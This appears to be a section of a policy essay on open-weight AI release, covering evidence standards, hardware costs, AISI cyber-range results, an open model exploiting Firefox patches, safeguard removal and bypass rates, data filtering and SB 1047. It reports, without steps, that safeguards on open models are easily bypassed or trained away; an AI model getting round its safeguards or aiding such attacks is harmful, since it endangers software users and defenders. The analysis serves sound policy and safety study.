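In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object to setting too high a standard of evidence. They criticise several politicians and investors and a later article by Bommasani and 16 others, but their argument also applies to the NTIA comment. They point out that companies hold much of the relevant evidence and disclose it selectively, and that researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A new kind of disaster also leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle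 Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document and disclose risks.

The 2024 comment had already partly done this, since its signatories asked for more research funding and suggested disclosure requirements. The remaining dispute is over whether developers should publish powerful models while the research is under way. A developer can release a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one, which favours waiting. But waiting means losing some research and competition, and the framework has no way to count that loss.

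### Cost and ease of use

Skowron returned to the subject as a co-author of *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what people need before they can use a published model. Skowron and co-authors argue that release makes a model available, but its effects also depend on cost, how easy it is to use, and what it can do for a particular user.

They illustrate the cost with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters. Stored at one byte per parameter, its weights take up 405 gigabytes. They recommend at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, to run this version. At the original precision of two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 810 gigabytes and need 11 chips. Very long inputs require another 123 gigabytes, which brings the total to 12 chips. At about $25,000 each, the chips cost at least $200,000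 for the smaller version and $300,000 for the larger, excluding servers and electricity.

Few fraudsters would buy such a machine, but Solaiman and colleagues note that people can rent the hardware, and that some much smaller models run on a personal computer. Other companies also offered the Llama model through their own services, for about $16 per million tokens of output. Those companies can monitor their customers, so a criminal who uses one of these services for convenience gives up some of the secrecy that makes open weights attractive.

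Ease of use matters for closed models as well. A simple chat window lets someone with no technical training produce harmful material, and people used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard to write malicious code. Apps built on image models have made it possible for schoolchildren to create fake sexual images. Disinformation does little damage unless it reaches an audience, so the websites that distribute it also affect the risk. These points fit Skowron's argument at CSIS that policy should not concentrate on weights. The critics' objection still stands, though, because cheaper hardware and better interfaces also make it easier to misuse models that developers can no longer recall.

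The paper has seven authors, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. According to a note on the first page, authorship does not mean endorsement of every aspect of the paper. Skowron and Hendrycks could therefore both be authors and still disagree about whether a particular model's weights should be public.

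## Whether the answer holds as open models become more capable

In February 2024, Skowron, Kapoor and their co-authors rated the added risk from automated vulnerability detection as low. They assumed that defenders would keep the better tools and that stronger models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. They were optimistic because defenders have better access to their own systems, so they can use AI to watch for signs of an attack at a speed and scale that people can't match. But the researchers tried ChatGPT and Llama 2, and much stronger models now exist.

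### Cyberattacks by closed and open models

The most alarming recent results come from closed models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, built a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. No model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

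Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network was also small and had no real users.

A criminal who wants to use these models has to go through OpenAI's service and its safeguards, so the results don't count directly against open models. But open models have tended to reach the same level some months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, measured the delay in two ways. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before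 it. In a simulated 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treated the longer attack as weaker evidence because it had fewer tests of that kind. It also warned that the closed models of April 2026 had made an unusually large jump, which open models might not repeat on the same schedule. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release, but was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

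Z.ai published a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, ranks it first among open models and level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once and never completed the other ten, though this was still the best result the firm had recorded for an open model.

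The best current estimate of the gap is thus about half a year. If that holds, an open model could match AISI's December results around the middle of 2027, or sooner if the gap keeps shrinking. This date is extrapolated from tests of earlier models and could easily be wrong by months in either direction.

### An experiment with Firefox

One experiment bears more directly on the 2024 rating because it used an open model to attack real software. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) studied the days between a browser maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information available when each version came out. In a controlled environment, it built working attacks on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 of computing power each. The fastest attempt took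 12 hours.

The low price per attack leaves out a lot of preparation. The whole Firefox project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about the same total spending. The most recent Firefox attacks also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October after the researchers reported it. Ament and colleagues did not say whether open models favour attackers or defenders overall.

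Their result weakens the idea, which even Seger and colleagues tentatively accepted in 2023, that defenders can usually repair a software flaw quickly and completely. Here the published repair helped the attacker find the flaw. Defenders can respond by keeping fixes private until they are ready to send them out and by updating more often. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but the model needed less than two days.

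Defenders have gained a great deal too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This fits the assumption that defenders would have the better tools, but they had them first because a company kept its weights private, which complicates a general defence of open release.

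The safeguards of open and closed models also differ more than Kapoor and colleagues expected in 2024. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. But AISI also found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models, and Ament and colleagues triggered none.

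The "low" rating was reasonable for the models of February 2024, but it doesn't automatically apply to those of late 2026. Attackers have since gained abilities that the original analysis did not need to cover, and nobody has yet shown whether defenders have gained more.

### Availability and proven harm

People who want a model that never refuses can now find one easily. In May 2026, NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models from which users had removed the safeguards by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024. Removing safeguards used to require an expert, but new tools have automated it.

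These figures measure supply, and some of the 6,000 may be near-copies of each other. They don't show how many people use the models or for what. Developers can't see what happens on users' own computers, so good figures on use may never exist.

NPR describes the evidence of misuse as anecdotal. Several people on X said they had made pornography with such models. Someone in a chat room that supports Islamic State claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended a tool for removing safeguards to someone who wanted to make scam calls. NPR does not report that any of these cases led to an attack or fraud. It also notes that people have used well-known closed chatbots to plan mass violence, so a refusal policy does not guarantee that a model won't be misused.

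The evidence is much stronger for sexual images of children. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic abuse material. Skowron and co-authors had already accepted in 2024 that open models increased this risk. On this risk, at least, later evidence supports their method, but also the critics' complaint that nobody could withdraw the models after release.

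Models without safeguards also have legitimate uses. Security researchers need them to study attacks, and police may use them to simulate what a terrorist would do. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open model to help defend itself during a breach. It also reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. A model that never refuses can help an attacker as well as the company under attack.

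### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

AISI says some of its own safety research requires access to model weights, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek's R1 model let independent researchers study a system close to the frontier. EleutherAI's main recent contribution concerns the critics' strongest technical point, that users can train away a published model's safeguards.

Most safeguards teach a finished model to refuse, which leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which Skowron did not co-write, Kyle O'Brien, Stella Biderman and others from EleutherAI, the UK institute and elsewhere tried to keep that knowledge out of the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material useful for biological weapons filtered out. Then they attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the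 missing subject.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, add that the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. But it also removed many harmless documents, which a developer who wants a model to help with medical research may not accept.

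Filtering has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information from a prompt or a search tool, and someone with enough data and computing power can teach it the missing subject. Casper and colleagues cite another team that tried a form of filtering on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and found it ineffective. They conclude that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and that it does little to control general tendencies such as a willingness to answer harmful requests.

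EleutherAI's safeguard may also be of little use against hacking, the risk that has grown most clearly. Finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit, so a model without knowledge of attacks may be poor at defense. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question. The safeguard is therefore promising for open developers concerned about biology, but it doesn't address the concerns that AISI's cyber results raise.

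### The dispute over legal restrictions

EleutherAI told the US consultation in 2024 that restricting open weights would have large drawbacks and little benefit. NTIA declined to recommend restrictions that July but left open the possibility that more capable models would change the answer.

The argument that restricting open models achieves little has become stronger in one respect. Z.ai, a Chinese company, makes the leading open model for cyberattacks, and an American law would not have stopped the model's release. Skowron warned at CSIS that American restraint would push researchers towards foreign models. But preventing the release of a model that can attack current browsers would achieve more than preventing that of Llama 2.

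SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August 2024 that the bill would hurt researchers and small companies that depend on open models. No individuals signed the letter, so it is evidence of EleutherAI's position but not of Skowron's own.

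They supported the bill's plan for public computing resources, but objected to requiring developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models, and versions modified by others, would not enable critical harm. They argued that the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will write a ransom note with it. They also disliked that a proposed state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have the power to decide which models the law covered.

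Their last request, for a wider definition of open-source AI, fits EleutherAI less well. They made it because many developers attach legal or technical limits to their models so that people use them safely. EleutherAI publishes its own models without such limits, and Skowron defends that practice on principle.

The bill's supporters replied that it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A ransom note would not count as such a harm, and the bill would not have covered Pythia, since its threshold of 10²⁶ operations is several thousand times what the largest Pythia models needed. Developers would also not have had to shut down copies outside their control. A week after the letter, Wiener accepted amendments that replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and dropped the Frontier Model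 Division. These changes dealt with two of the complaints made by the three organisations.

It did not satisfy Mozilla (2024), which kept warning about serious harm to open source after the legislature passed the bill on 29 August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Kapoor had made a similar point about image models in December 2023. Newsom's reason could equally justify a law that covers more models, so it is hardly an endorsement of open release.

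### Release after proof of safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes putting the burden of proof on developers. They would publish the weights of advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Weaker models could stay fully open, while more dangerous ones would go to selected users or remain closed. By contrast, the 2024 comment to NTIA by Biderman and her co-signatories asked those who wanted restrictions to prove that open models added risk.

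Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but don't accept this as evidence of safety. They point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another releases something similar with little testing. They also want rules to distinguish between models, since some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. EleutherAI's small research models would presumably be easy to approve under such rules.

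It is hard to say what would prove that a powerful open model is safe to release. A company can show that its model refuses harmful requests, but this means little if users can remove the refusals in minutes. An evaluator would therefore have to test what the model can do after a determined user has modified it, and ask whether society could cope with that. Few developers of leading models could show that a modified version lacks dangerous hacking abilities, so their case would depend on whether society could cope with them.

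Z.ai has already tried a modest version of staged release. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access. Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards were still weak when the weights came out. A delay can give defenders time to prepare, but it doesn't make the model safer unless the developer is willing to cancel the release.

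Many companies oppose tighter control. In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta, Hugging Face and over a hundred others signed an open letter in support of open-weight AI. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supports open models without dangerous capabilities. Hugging Face and EleutherAI had written jointly to Wiener two years earlier, but that does not show what Skowron thinks of the 2026 letter.

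Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post about the letter, argues for waiting even though it says open models will probably cause trouble. Hacking might cost billions of dollars, but governments would react long before it destroyed the internet. AI-assisted bioterrorism is more frightening, but the post says early attacks would probably be small enough to serve as a warning. The main weakness of this argument, which the post acknowledges, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that the first one might come when models are already very dangerous.

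A second weakness goes back to the original objection to open weights. A ban passed after the first serious attack could stop later releases, but the model the attackers used would still be on thousands of computers. Waiting is therefore easier to defend for hacking, where people can repair software and restore stolen money, than for a pathogen that spreads.
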